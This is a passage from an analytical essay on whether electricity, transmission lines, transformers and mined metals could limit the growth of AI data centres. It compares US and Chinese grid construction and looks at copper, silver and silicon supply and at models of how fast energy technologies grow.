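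The 76 GW estimate is probably too high as a forecast. Norris and colleagues compared total supply and demand within each region but did not check whether local power lines could carry the load to a particular site. Generators would also have to run much more. A nearly constant load of 76 GW would use about 15% of current American electricity output, and most of the extra electricity would have to come from gas and coal plants. These plants need time for repairs, usually in spring and autumn, when demand is low. During the Second World War, American utilities no longer had these periods of low demand, and their equipment deteriorated as a result. But even half of the estimate would exceed the IEA's highest projection for on-site gas power by 2030.

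### Running AI on 5 or 10% of American electricity

American generators, including rooftop solar panels, produced 4,528 TWh in 2025, as Richter reports from EIA data. That is an average of 517 GW. The table shows how much AI capacity could run on 5% or 10% of this supply if AI equipment draws 70% of its capacity on average. The last two columns use Ostrovsky's figures of 29 kWh a day for an average household and an average of 120 GW for American industry.

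| Share of US supply | Average power | AI capacity supported | Same as the use of | Share of industry's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 GW | 37 GW | 21 million homes | 22% |
| 10% | 52 GW | 74 GW | 43 million homes | 43% |

Five per cent would run more AI capacity than the world had at the end of 2025. Ten per cent would cover the 50 GW that Anthropic expects American AI to need by 2028, or three-quarters of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky says American AI data centres could demand by the end of the decade. All American data centres together used 183 TWh in 2024, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. That was about 4% of the national supply, and much of it went to computing other than AI.

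If existing plants ran for more hours, AI could take this share without anyone else using less. If the supply were fixed, other customers would have to give up power, and AI companies could outbid nearly all of them. Bitcoin miners and smelters would probably give up power first, because electricity is one of their largest costs and they cannot easily raise their prices. Together they could free at most about 13 average GW, half of what a 5% share requires, so other factories, businesses or households would have to cut back too.

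Most households would keep their electricity and pay more for it. Many pay fixed rates and hardly respond to short price spikes. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions in which suppliers pay power plants to be available in future years. The total cost of these payments rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, according to Works in Progress. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that where utilities pay such fees based on forecasts, households can face higher bills before anyone has built the data centres.

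The effect on prices depends heavily on these rules. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts, had a much smaller rise. Before 2025, states where demand grew often had lower average prices, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales.

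Other customers also bear a risk when a utility builds plants for one data centre. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy had given assurances that Meta would pay for the roughly $20 billion of power infrastructure its data centre needs. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that an Entergy executive acknowledged in October 2026 that other customers could pay part of the bill. That could happen if Meta left early, or even if it stayed for its full twenty-year contract, because some of the plants would not be paid off by then. Entergy still expects the project to save other customers $4 billion but does not guarantee it.

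### Is power a weak constraint?

Many analysts regard electricity as the main limit on American AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called it the "most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity. But in December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power was less of a bottleneck than people think. The essay appeared in Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which carries its writers' own views, but Ostrovsky's later guide for Epoch makes much the same case.

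Energy is cheap compared with AI hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, even at a high price. At the 2025 rate of investment, a gigawatt of AI capacity cost about $37 billion. A gas plant of the same size costs $2.5 billion, or $4.25 billion with 70% extra capacity, which is about 11% of the investment in the data centre. Buying 1 GW continuously at the average household rate of 16 cents per kWh would cost $1.4 billion a year, roughly an eighth of the data centre's estimated revenue. Such a company can choose rented turbines, solar panels with batteries, or a flexible grid connection, although each costs more or is less convenient than ordinary grid power.

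Even when power is a small share of costs, it can be slow to arrive. Works in Progress agrees that America has enough electricity but locates the bottleneck in the grid connection process. The median new power plant waited 55 months in 2023, compared with less than 20 in 2005. Grid operators handle requests in order of arrival, so a company cannot pay to go first. Speculative applications make the queue longer. In October 2025 data centres were seeking 143.5 GW of connections on the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand is 85.9 GW. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, which would let AI companies pay to connect sooner.

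Equipment poses a similar problem. A rich buyer can get a turbine sooner by taking another customer's place in the queue, but that does not increase manufacturers' total output, which takes years to expand. The Epoch argument is therefore much stronger for one company, or for an industry that needs a small share of the world's output, than for an industry that needs most of it.

Developers may also be unable to buy public consent. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered a statewide pause on new large data centres. That November, American voters sided against data centre development in 37 of 38 local ballot contests, according to Occhino. Developers can still move to more welcoming places, as SpaceX in effect did at Starbase, but each refusal leaves fewer sites with good access to gas and power lines.

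So far, events fit Epoch's view better than the claim that AI is running out of power. Data centres' power needs have roughly doubled each year, and xAI found nearly 1.8 GW for a single project in about a year. The memory used in AI chips is also in short supply, and the IEA expects that shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

The argument is weaker for the 2030s. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW in 2035, when they would need more electricity than all American customers buy today. AI companies could not meet that demand by outbidding other users or restarting old plants, so they would have to pay for a second power system as large as the present one and start building it years in advance.

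## How fast transmission lines have been built

A new power station is useful only if its electricity can reach customers. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end, and substations connect the lines and isolate faults. If any of this equipment is missing or fully loaded, the station has to wait or run below capacity.

At the end of 2025, American developers had 2,130 GW of projects waiting for grid connections, according to the *2025 State of the Markets Report* (2026) by staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator. That is 1.7 times the capacity of all existing American plants. Most of these projects will never be built, since developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made after 2000. But serious projects wait too. In a survey cited by Works in Progress, power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay.

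### Why miles of line are a poor measure

Two counts of the transmission lines completed in the United States in 2025 differ about thirtyfold. FERC (2025) counted 14,736 miles that entered service between March and November. Utility Dive (2026), using a different FERC series, reports figures totaling 475 miles for January to November, down from about 1,700 a year earlier. The larger count probably includes upgraded and rebuilt lines.

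Most of the mileage is also in small lines. The U.S. Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) finds that utilities completed between 8,700 and 12,500 circuit-miles a year from 2016 to 2023, counting new, upgraded and rebuilt lines of at least 69 kilovolts (kV). Two-thirds of the mileage completed from 2016 to 2024 was at 69 or 138 kV, and only 4% was at 500 kV or above.

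The power a line carries equals its voltage times its current, and the energy it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage therefore halves the current needed for the same power and cuts the loss to a quarter. *Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports that delivering power over a 765 kV line can cost up to 75% less per megawatt than over a 230 kV line.

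A better measure is the gigawatt-kilometre, which multiplies a line's capacity by its length. Shreve and colleagues put the whole American transmission system at about 150,000 gigawatt-miles, or 240,000 gigawatt-kilometres. The measure is imperfect because a network can't fully load all its lines at once.

### China's ultra-high-voltage lines

China calls a line ultra-high-voltage (UHV) if it runs at 800 kV or more with direct current, or 1,000 kV or more with alternating current. One of the newest UHV lines connects the deserts around Hami, in Xinjiang, to the city of Chongqing. According to Seetao, the government approved it in July 2023 and construction started that August. *UHV line addresses imbalance in energy map* (Zheng, 2025) reports that it was fully operational in June 2025. The 2,260 km line took 22 months to build and cost $4 billion. At its rated 8 GW, it provides 18,000 gigawatt-kilometres,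 about 7% as much as the entire American system.

The line delivered 25.1 TWh in its first year, according to China Daily. That is an average of 2.9 GW, or 36% of capacity, though the line averaged 5.4 GW on its busiest day. Planners had expected over 36 TWh a year.

State Grid put more than 18,000 km of UHV lines into operation between the start of 2021 and August 2025, about 3,900 km a year, according to GMT8 Press (2025). Over the same period, the capacity of lines between provinces and regions grew by 30% to more than 350 GW, or roughly 17 GW a year. Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra-high voltage transmission lines by 2030* (2026) reports that State Grid expects this capacity to grow another 35% by 2030. Starting from the 370 GW that S&P Global gives for the end of 2025, that growth would average about 26 GW a year.

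New solar and wind plants in China added 54 average GW of output in 2025, far more than these lines could have moved. Most of the new supply therefore has to be used in the province that generates it, which requires many shorter lines. Grid companies built 47,529 km of new lines at 220 kV and above in 2025, about 40% more than in 2024, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, China's investment in power grid construction projects increased by 5.1%* (2026).

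### Texas builds lines before wind farms

The largest recent American transmission programme was the Competitive Renewable Energy Zones in Texas. Utilities would not build lines from the windy west of the state to the cities until there were wind farms to connect, which developers would not build without the lines. In 2005 the legislature told regulators to choose the best wind areas and order the lines built before the wind farms.

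Texas regulators chose a plan in 2008, and utilities finished it around the end of 2013, between five and six years later and more than eight years after the law was passed. They built about 3,600 miles (5,800 km) of 345 kV lines, designed to carry 18.5 GW of wind power. The programme cost nearly $7 billion, compared with a 2008 estimate of $4.9 billion. One state commission could approve all the lines and spread their cost over all customers on the main Texas grid, which saved years of argument.

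The lines worked as intended, and the share of potential output that Texas wind farms lost to curtailment fell from 17% in 2009 to only about 1% in 2013. But many of the lines run in parallel, so their total length overstates how far they move power. If 18.5 GW travels about 400 km from the wind farms to the cities, the programme provided about 7,400 gigawatt-kilometres, less than half as much as the Hami–Chongqing line.

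### The American decline since 2013

The United States completed nearly 4,000 miles of lines at 345 kV and above in 2013, its best year since at least 2010, and the Texas programme accounted for much of that. Shreve and colleagues first counted 322 miles for 2024, but Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), which supported their study, corrected the figure to 888 miles after FERC revised its data. In the first eleven months of 2025, the total was 373 miles.

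The correction weakens one of the study's arguments. Shreve and colleagues blamed the slow pace of power line construction on divided permitting authority, pointing out that gas pipelines, which FERC alone can approve, grew by 530 miles in 2024. With the corrected figure, power lines grew more than pipelines that year. Pipelines still grew faster over five years, averaging 534 miles a year, but the corrected average for power lines is about 460 miles a year instead of 345.

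The table converts these records to gigawatt-kilometres, assuming 5 GW for each alternating-current line and 8 GW for each direct-current line in China, and 1.2 GW per line in the United States. The US figure is roughly what Shreve and colleagues' estimate of future needs implies.

| Lines completed | Kilometres per year | Gigawatt-kilometres per year |
|---|---|---|
| State Grid, UHV, 2021 to August 2025 | 3,900 | 20,000–31,000 |
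| United States, 345 kV and above, 2013 | 6,400 | 7,700 |
| United States, 345 kV and above, 2024 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| United States, 345 kV and above, January–November 2025 | 600 | 700 |
| Estimated American need to 2050 | 8,000 | 9,700 |

The United States built more kilometres of transmission line in its record year, 2013, than State Grid's UHV programme built in an average year, but the State Grid lines could carry about three times as much in total.

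American construction will probably stay well below the estimated need. Grid planners listed 7,098 miles of lines at 345 kV and above as planned or under construction through 2032, or about 900 miles a year. Utilities often finish less than they plan. For 2024 they had forecast 911 miles of lines above 100 kV, but FERC initially counted 416 miles above 115 kV.

### SunZia: seventeen years, three of them construction

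SunZia is a 552-mile line that brings wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Permitting began in 2009, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The federal land agency approved the route in January 2015 and granted the right of way in 2016 (SunZia Transmission, *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project*, 2026). In 2022 the owner changed the design from two alternating-current lines to a single direct-current line, so engineers had to repeat the grid studies, which took until May 2023.

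Construction started in September 2023. The owner energised the line in 2025, and the line and its wind farm were fully operational in June 2026, according to Pattern Energy's *SunZia comes online, transforming power delivery in the United States* (2026). Construction and testing took 33 months of the project's roughly seventeen years. Halving that time would have saved less than a year and a half.

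The Hami–Chongqing line is more than twice as long and took 22 months, so Chinese crews were faster. But the larger difference probably came before construction. Chinese planners must also have spent time on the route before the formal approval, so the whole project took longer than 22 months.

Lines that stay within one utility's territory are finished much faster. Texas planners identified the need for two short lines near Corpus Christi in June 2020. The grid operator declared them critical, which limited the state's review to 180 days, and both were finished by the end of 2024. By contrast, Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin, won regional approval in 2011 but didn't open until September 2024, after lawsuits over its path through a wildlife refuge.

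Lines between regions may be the most valuable, but they are the hardest to agree on. From 2012 to 2023, wholesale prices in Texas and neighbouring grids differed by an average of $31 to $48 per megawatt-hour, according to the Department of Energy's draft. A 1 GW link that always sent power towards the higher price would have earned $270 million to $420 million a year. Federal rules have required regions to coordinate since 2011, but they have not produced any interregional lines. Local utilities, which built 98% of the circuit-miles completed between 2016 and 2024, have little reason to plan lines that bring in competitors' power.

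### More power through existing routes

Utilities can avoid most of these disputes by improving the lines they already have. An ordinary overhead conductor has aluminium strands around a steel core. It heats up as it carries more current, and the metal expands until the line sags too close to the ground. Newer conductors have a core of carbon fibre or another composite, which expands less and leaves room for more aluminium. Replacing the old conductors typically doubles a line's capacity, usually for less than half the cost of a new line. The gain is smaller on long lines, where voltage and stability limit capacity, rather than heat.

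The usual American figures for new lines exclude these replacements (pv magazine USA, *Transmission build last year was at one-fifth the pace needed*, 2025), so they understate how much the grid has gained.

Better measurement can also raise the capacity of existing lines. Operators traditionally limit a line to what it could safely carry on a hot, still day. In 2022 the Pennsylvania utility PPL began using sensors to adjust the limits of a few congested lines to the actual weather, which raised their capacity by roughly a fifth on average.

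Batteries let a line carry more energy by spreading its use over the day. In Ember's Las Vegas example, a 1 GW line with a battery can carry the output of solar panels that would otherwise need a line of nearly 5 GW at midday. Batteries near customers can also charge before a line becomes congested. Congestion cost Americans about $12 billion in 2024, and most congestion costs arise in 5% of hours.

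Texas already relies on this kind of flexibility. Its grid operator lets new plants connect before all the upgrades are ready if they reduce output when lines are full. Texas's battery capacity also grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025. Other American grids offer similar terms, but developers have requested full service for 87% of the capacity in those grids' queues, because plants without it cannot collect payments for being available at peak times.

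### Does transmission limit growth separately from generation?

Whether transmission lines can be built fast enough for AI depends mostly on how far the power has to travel. Anthropic's estimate implies about 12 GW of new American AI capacity a year. If all of it needed new lines 500 km long, the country would have to build 6,000 gigawatt-kilometres a year, which is three to four times what it built in 2024 but less than it built in 2013. Carrying the 100 GW a year that OpenAI's Lehane proposed over the same distance would take 50,000 gigawatt-kilometres a year, more than State Grid's UHV programme has averaged.

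Data centres can avoid most transmission limits by locating next to power plants, as some already do with on-site generation, and sending their results over optical fibre. Existing cities and factories cannot move, so transmission lines limit how much distant power they can receive. In principle, an AI industry that chose its sites for their power supply could grow much faster than the transmission network.

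Cost is no more of an obstacle for transmission than for generation. Even at several times the Hami–Chongqing line's $0.5 billion per gigawatt, an American line would add only a few per cent to the cost of an AI data centre. But AI companies can't wait seventeen years for a line.

### Transformers and cables

A data centre next to a power plant still needs transformers. Generators produce electricity at a lower voltage than long lines use, and servers need a much lower voltage still. A large power transformer has a core of special magnetic steel and a set of copper windings, which skilled workers wrap in paper insulation. The factory then dries the assembly under vacuum, fills the tank with oil and tests it. Most large units are custom designs, so production is hard to speed up.

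The IEA found in early 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for large transformers and two to three years for cables, almost twice as long as in 2021. Some direct-current cables took more than five years. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. A developer could therefore wait more than two years for the transformer for a solar farm that takes months to build.

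The cable shortage affects fewer projects because it is underground and undersea routes that need insulated high-voltage cable. This cable is hard to make, since a fault anywhere in the insulation can ruin a long section. Overhead lines such as SunZia use bare aluminium and steel conductors, which are much easier to make. But long direct-current lines also need converter stations, which only a few companies supply.

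Transformer and cable manufacturers are expanding production. Hitachi Energy is investing about $457 million in a transformer factory in Virginia that it plans to open in 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in North Carolina in 2027. In Sweden, the cable maker NKT is adding a factory, due in 2027, with a 200-metre tower where cable hangs vertically while its insulation sets. These projects take two to four years, about as long as expanding gas turbine production. Like turbine makers, transformer makers have to judge whether demand will last, but they risk less if AI spending falls because utilities everywhere need to replace ageing units.

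## How fast mining and refining can grow

Transformers, turbines and solar panels start as ore, so the factories that make them can expand only as fast as mines and refineries supply more metal. How much metal they need depends on the kind of power plant being built.

### Tonnes per gigawatt

The table shows roughly how much material each technology contains per gigawatt, first of nameplate capacity and then of average output. The copper figures come from the IEA. Those for steel, concrete and aluminium are round numbers from engineering inventories, which often differ by half or more. Published steel figures for gas plants differ tenfold, depending on how much of the site they cover.

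| Tonnes | Solar | Onshore wind | Nuclear | Gas, combined-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, per GW | 68,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 3,000–30,000 |
| Steel, per average GW | 570,000 | 360,000 | 44,000 | 5,000–51,000 |
| Concrete, per GW | 61,000 | 330,000 | 180,000 | 50,000–100,000 |
| Concrete, per average GW | 510,000 | 980,000 | 200,000 | 86,000–170,000 |
| Copper, per GW | 2,800 | 2,900 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
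| Copper, per average GW | 23,000 | 8,600 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Aluminium, per GW | 7,500 | 1,000 | little | 200 |
| Aluminium, per average GW | 63,000 | 3,000 | little | 300 |
| Silicon, per GW | 2,000 | | | |
| Silicon, per average GW | 17,000 | | | |
| Silver, per GW | 10 | | | |
| Silver, per average GW | 86 | | | |

The silicon and silver figures are based on the solar industry's annual technology survey, as reported in PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). The table uses the global capacity factor of 12% for solar and American capacity factors for the other technologies to calculate average output. At typical American sites, solar would need over a third less of each material for the same average output.

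When materials are counted per unit of average output instead of nameplate capacity, solar goes from needing a third as much concrete as nuclear power to more than twice as much, and from twice as much copper to fourteen times as much. Solar also replaces wind as the source that needs the most steel.

Gas plants contain little material but need fuel. A plant that delivers an average of one gigawatt burns about a million tonnes of gas a year, roughly the weight of all the steel and concrete in a solar farm with the same average output.

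### How fast metal output has grown

*Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (Kavlak, McNerney and colleagues, 2015) compares the growth in metal output that solar expansion would require with past growth. It fits an exponential trend to the yearly world output of 32 metals over every 18-year period between 1972 and 2012, matching the length of its forecast from 2012 to 2030.

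The median growth rate was 2.3% a year. Only 5% of the rates exceeded 9%, and the highest was 14.7%, which would multiply output almost twelvefold in 18 years. For each metal used in solar panels, they then calculated

output needed in 2030 = solar capacity added that year × tonnes per gigawatt + demand from other uses

with other uses growing at the metal's own median historical rate. In their main scenario the world would have 1,850 GW of solar capacity in 2030 and would add 275 GW that year.

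If all those panels used silicon, silicon output would have to grow by only 2.5% a year, from 7.8 to 12.2 million tonnes. Thin-film panels use much thinner layers, but of rarer materials. Panels made with copper, indium, gallium and selenium would require indium output to grow by 14% a year, from 780 to 8,250 tonnes. Cadmium telluride panels would require tellurium output to grow by 23% a year, faster than output of any of the 32 metals had grown.

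Indium is a by-product of zinc ore and tellurium of copper refining, and neither earns enough to justify mining more ore. Their output can therefore rise only until refiners recover all the indium and tellurium in the ore already mined for zinc and copper. Kavlak and colleagues put that ceiling at about 1,350 tonnes a year for indium and 1,430 for tellurium, a small fraction of what the scenario required. Silicon, by contrast, makes up 28% of the Earth's crust, and solar panels used only a tiny share of silicon output. Even for silicon panels to generate all the world's electricity in 2030, silicon production would have needed to grow only at a rate within the historical range.

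Solar power has since grown much faster than in their main scenario. Capacity passed the scenario's 2030 figure of 1,850 GW during 2024, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025). About 98% of the market is crystalline silicon, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. The scarcity of indium and tellurium did not hold back solar power overall, though it may have held back thin-film makers.

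The historical rates are a weaker guide to how fast miners could raise output if demand surged. Metal output grew by 2.3% a year mostly because demand grew no faster, and 18-year averages obscure shorter periods of faster growth.

### Four cases of faster growth

| Material | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, Chinese capacity | 0.3 million t, 2017 | 3.25 million t, 2024 | 41% |
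| Lithium, world output | 32,500 t, 2015 | 290,000 t, 2025 | 24% |
| Nickel, Indonesian output | about 0.77 million t, 2020 | 2.6 million t, 2025 | 28% |
| Aluminium, Chinese output | about 3 million t, 2000 | 45 million t, 2025 | 11% |

The polysilicon figures come from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* and pv magazine's *China dominates global polysilicon capacity, says Bernreuter Research* (2025). Polysilicon output had to grow much faster than output of the less refined silicon that Kavlak and colleagues measured.

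Lithium is the best evidence about mining, because the figure covers nearly the whole world and most of the growth came from new or larger mines and brine operations. The starting figure follows from the national shares in IISD's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026). In *Lithium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, Jaskula (2026) reports that output rose by 31% in 2025 alone, partly because of the high prices of 2021 to early 2023. Lithium carbonate averaged $63,700 a tonne in 2022 and $9,000 in 2025, so much of the new supply arrived after prices had fallen. Mali's output rose from 770 to 9,400 tonnes in a year after two mines opened. But lithium started from a small base, and its ten-year increase of about a quarter of a million tonnes is roughly 1% of what copper mines produce in a year.

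The two national records are weaker evidence of how fast world output can grow, because some of the growth replaced output elsewhere. Indonesia's nickel boom depended mainly on Chinese investment (Mining Technology, 2026, *Capacity additions to lift Indonesia's nickel supply in 2026*). Indonesia's output rose by 13% in 2025, but world output rose by only 5% (Stewart, 2026, *Nickel*), and Australia's fell by more than half after low prices led companies to idle mines. World aluminium output has also grown by less than 5% a year since 2000.

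Governments have since restrained both industries. Indonesia cut its nickel ore quota from 379 million tonnes in 2025 to between 260 and 270 million in 2026, partly to support prices, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Indonesia announces significantly lower nickel RKAB quotas* (2026). China limits its aluminium smelting capacity to about 45 million tonnes a year, and its smelters are running at that limit, according to Merrill's *Aluminum* (2026).

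### Refineries take about three years, mines far longer

Bernreuter Research estimates that engineering, building and starting up a polysilicon plant can easily take three years. Once production starts, a new company can grow quickly. Qinghai Lihao entered the world's top ten in 2023, its second year of operation, and ranked fifth in 2024, according to Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025).

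Even a three-year delay causes booms and busts. When solar demand took off in 2004, the world had 11 polysilicon plants. By 2010 it had 61, and more than 40 closed over the next two years or so. The research firm Thunder Said Energy estimates that factories ran at less than 45% of capacity in 2025, during the present glut. TaiyangNews' *Bernreuter Research Warns Of Polysilicon Shortage By 2028* reports that the glut could turn into a shortage if too many plants close.

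The IEA has estimated that mines take more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Exploration, feasibility studies and permits take up most of that time, and planning and building the mine take only the last four or five years. Companies can expand existing mines sooner, but only if there is suitable ore nearby, while a refinery can buy its ore anywhere.

Copper refineries can grow faster than the mines that supply them. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that China's output of refined copper rose from 12.4 to 14 million tonnes in 2025, although the country mined only 1.8 million. World mine output stayed at about 23 million tonnes, and refined output fell in Chile and Japan. *RANKED* (2026), a survey of the largest copper mines, reports that copper prices rose by 40% in 2025 and reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026. The higher price could not raise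 copper output much in the short term, because a large mine takes more than a year to open.

### The metal for 1,000 average gigawatts

Suppose the world wanted to add 1,000 average GW of solar power in one year, a little over a quarter of its present electricity supply. At a capacity factor of 12%, that takes about 8,300 GW of panels:

copper: 8,300 GW × 2,800 tonnes per GW = 23 million tonnes

silver: 8,300 GW × 10.3 tonnes per GW = 85,000 tonnes

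The copper would equal the output of the world's mines in 2025, so mining would have to double for other customers to keep getting what they use now. Doubling takes 30 years at the median rate that Kavlak and colleagues found, five years at the highest rate they found and a little over three at lithium's recent pace. Reactors with the same average output would need only 1.6 million tonnes of copper, though the shortage of large forgings would limit their construction before copper did.

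Silver looks worse, because mines produced 26,000 tonnes in 2025 (Hartingh, *Silver*, 2026), less than a third of what the panels would need. Estimates of the solar industry's silver use differ. The technology survey gives 7,244 tonnes for the 706 GW of panels shipped in 2025, whereas *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (pv magazine, 2026) gives 186.6 million ounces, or 5,800 tonnes. The same article forecasts 151 million ounces for 2026. If shipments stay level, the panels would need about 55,000 tonnes at that rate of use, still twice what mines produce.

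Paying more for silver would not raise output much, because most silver is a by-product of lead, zinc, copper and gold mining. The Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) reports that the average price rose by 42% in 2025 while mine output rose by 3%, and forecasts no growth in output in 2026. Silver supply could therefore limit the production of silicon panels, as indium supply could for thin-film panels, but silicon panels can be made without silver.

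### Using less, or using something else

High prices have already led solar manufacturers to use less silver. They used 6% less in 2025, even though the world installed more panels. The technology survey projects that the most common cell type will go from 10 milligrams of silver per watt to 6.3 by 2036. It also projects that silver contacts will shrink to 8% of the market for heterojunction cells, another type, with copper contacts making up the rest. Replacing all the silver in 8,300 GW of panels with an equal weight of copper would add only 0.4% to world copper demand.

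Panel makers have been reducing their use of silicon for longer. Bernreuter Research calculates that a gigawatt of panels installed in 2023 needed a quarter as much polysilicon as one installed in 2006. Thinner wafers, finer saws and more efficient cells contributed. Kavlak and colleagues assumed 2,900 tonnes per gigawatt in their middle case for 2030, and the industry already uses about a third less.

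Aluminium can replace copper in cables and much electrical equipment. It conducts less well, so the wire has to be thicker, but half a tonne of aluminium can replace a tonne of copper. Replacing all the copper in the example would take nearly 12 million tonnes of aluminium, on top of 62 million for panel frames and other parts. The total, nearly 74 million tonnes, is as much as all the world's smelters made in 2025.

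Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is plentiful, but smelting 74 million tonnes of aluminium at 15,000 kWh per tonne would use 1,110 TWh of electricity. Averaged over a year, that is 127 GW, an eighth of the supply the panels would add. Steel frames would reduce this electricity use.

### Running out and running late

Reserves are the ore that miners could extract profitably with present methods. Resources also include deposits that are known or suspected but not yet worth mining. Both figures can change. Jaskula notes that known lithium resources have grown substantially through exploration, and Kavlak and colleagues warn against treating reserves as a hard limit.

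Present solar farms also use far more material than a short-lived design would need, because they are built to last for decades. A system built to last one year could use panels of thin plastic film, iron-air batteries and long-distance aluminium lines. The panels would absorb light with perovskites, crystals that manufacturers do not yet use at large scale. The table below gives a design calculation of the materials this system would need, in millions of tonnes. The first column, 18 TW (18,000 average GW), roughly matches all the energy people use today, and the 6,000 TW column would require covering all land with panels.

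| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 |

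This system needs about 900 tonnes of copper per average gigawatt, one twenty-sixth of what solar farms use now. Building 100 TW would take more iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite, than present reserves hold. Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it would cost more, and other perovskite recipes might avoid caesium. Demand for tin and nickel would exceed their reserves before the system reached 1,000 TW. Demand for copper would still be within reserves at that point, and the USGS estimates that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion tonnes of it.

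Production rates can limit construction even where reserves are sufficient. Building 100 TW would take only 9% of copper reserves, but almost four years of world mine output. Even the 18 TW system would need a quarter of iodine reserves and nearly 50 years of output at the present rate of about 33,000 tonnes a year. Since the equipment lasts a year, its owners would then have to recycle nearly all of these materials or mine them again.

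If mining grows fast enough, the amount of ore in the ground also becomes a limit. At the present rate of mining, copper reserves would last 43 years. If mine output doubled every year, they would run out in the fifth year, and undiscovered deposits would last about two years more.

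## Growth curves and learning curves across technologies

Researchers have looked for patterns across many technologies and countries, because a pattern that held everywhere might also limit future growth. Some study how fast the use of a technology grows, and others study how its cost changes as people build more of it.

### How an S-curve works

A new technology usually grows slowly at first, then accelerates, and finally levels off, so a chart of its use over time looks like a stretched S. The usual formula is the logistic function:

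y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here y is the amount in use in year t, K is the ceiling, b sets the steepness, and t₀ is the year when y reaches half the ceiling. Yearly additions peak in that year, at K × b ÷ 4. Growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes (ln 81) ÷ b years, or about 4.4 ÷ b. Researchers fit the curve by choosing the values of K, b and t₀ that minimize the gaps between the formula and the yearly data.

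The ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. Under this formula the growth rate is b × (1 − y ÷ K), so a technology that has reached 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its initial rate, for example 27% a year instead of 30%. World solar output grew by 25% in 2023, 29% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, so ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide a slowdown of that size.

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) measured how large the resulting errors can be. They fitted curves to data up to 2015 and used them to predict solar power's share of world electricity in 2023. The logistic curve gave 1.5% and a simple exponential gave 12%, while the actual share was 5.3%.

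### Proposed speed limits

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, researchers at the oil company Shell, proposed what they called laws of energy growth. According to the summary in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012), a new energy technology grows by about 26% a year for two decades, or roughly a hundredfold. Once it supplies about 1% of the world's energy, it grows linearly, adding about the same amount every year until it reaches its final share.

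Shell's *not all roadmaps follow viable roads* (2017) offers a reason for the slowdown. If renewable capacity doubled every five years until the fleet was complete, factories would have to make half of the final fleet in the last five years and would then have few orders. Investors would lose the money they had put into those factories. *Beyond 2050* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) also accounts for the replacement of worn-out panels. It finds that if builders install more than about 70% of the final fleet within one panel lifetime, production overshoots and then swings up and down for decades. Both arguments assume that the market eventually stops growing, so they would not apply to an economy whose energy use kept multiplying.

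Wilson's team looked for a limit in the whole history of eight technologies, including coal, gas and nuclear plants, oil refineries, cars and jet aircraft. They fitted a logistic curve to the total capacity ever built in the region that adopted each one first. Then they compared the ceiling, adjusted for the size of the world's energy system at the time, with the years it took to grow from 10% to 90% of it. Technologies that became larger took longer, and the relationship was surprisingly regular:

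adjusted ceiling ≈ constant × e^(0.15 × years)

Each tenfold increase in final size was associated with about 15 more years of growth. The fitted line explained 84% of the variation in duration. Worldwide, growth lasted from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 years for cars.

By this measure, energy technologies spread more slowly in the climate scenarios Wilson's team examined than they had in the past. Nuclear power took more than 85 years to spread in every scenario, compared with 19 historically. But the 19-year figure is short partly because most countries stopped ordering reactors, so capacity levelled off early and at a low ceiling. The team also had only eight data points and did not control for cost or demand. They left out solar power because they could not fit a reliable ceiling while it was still growing exponentially.

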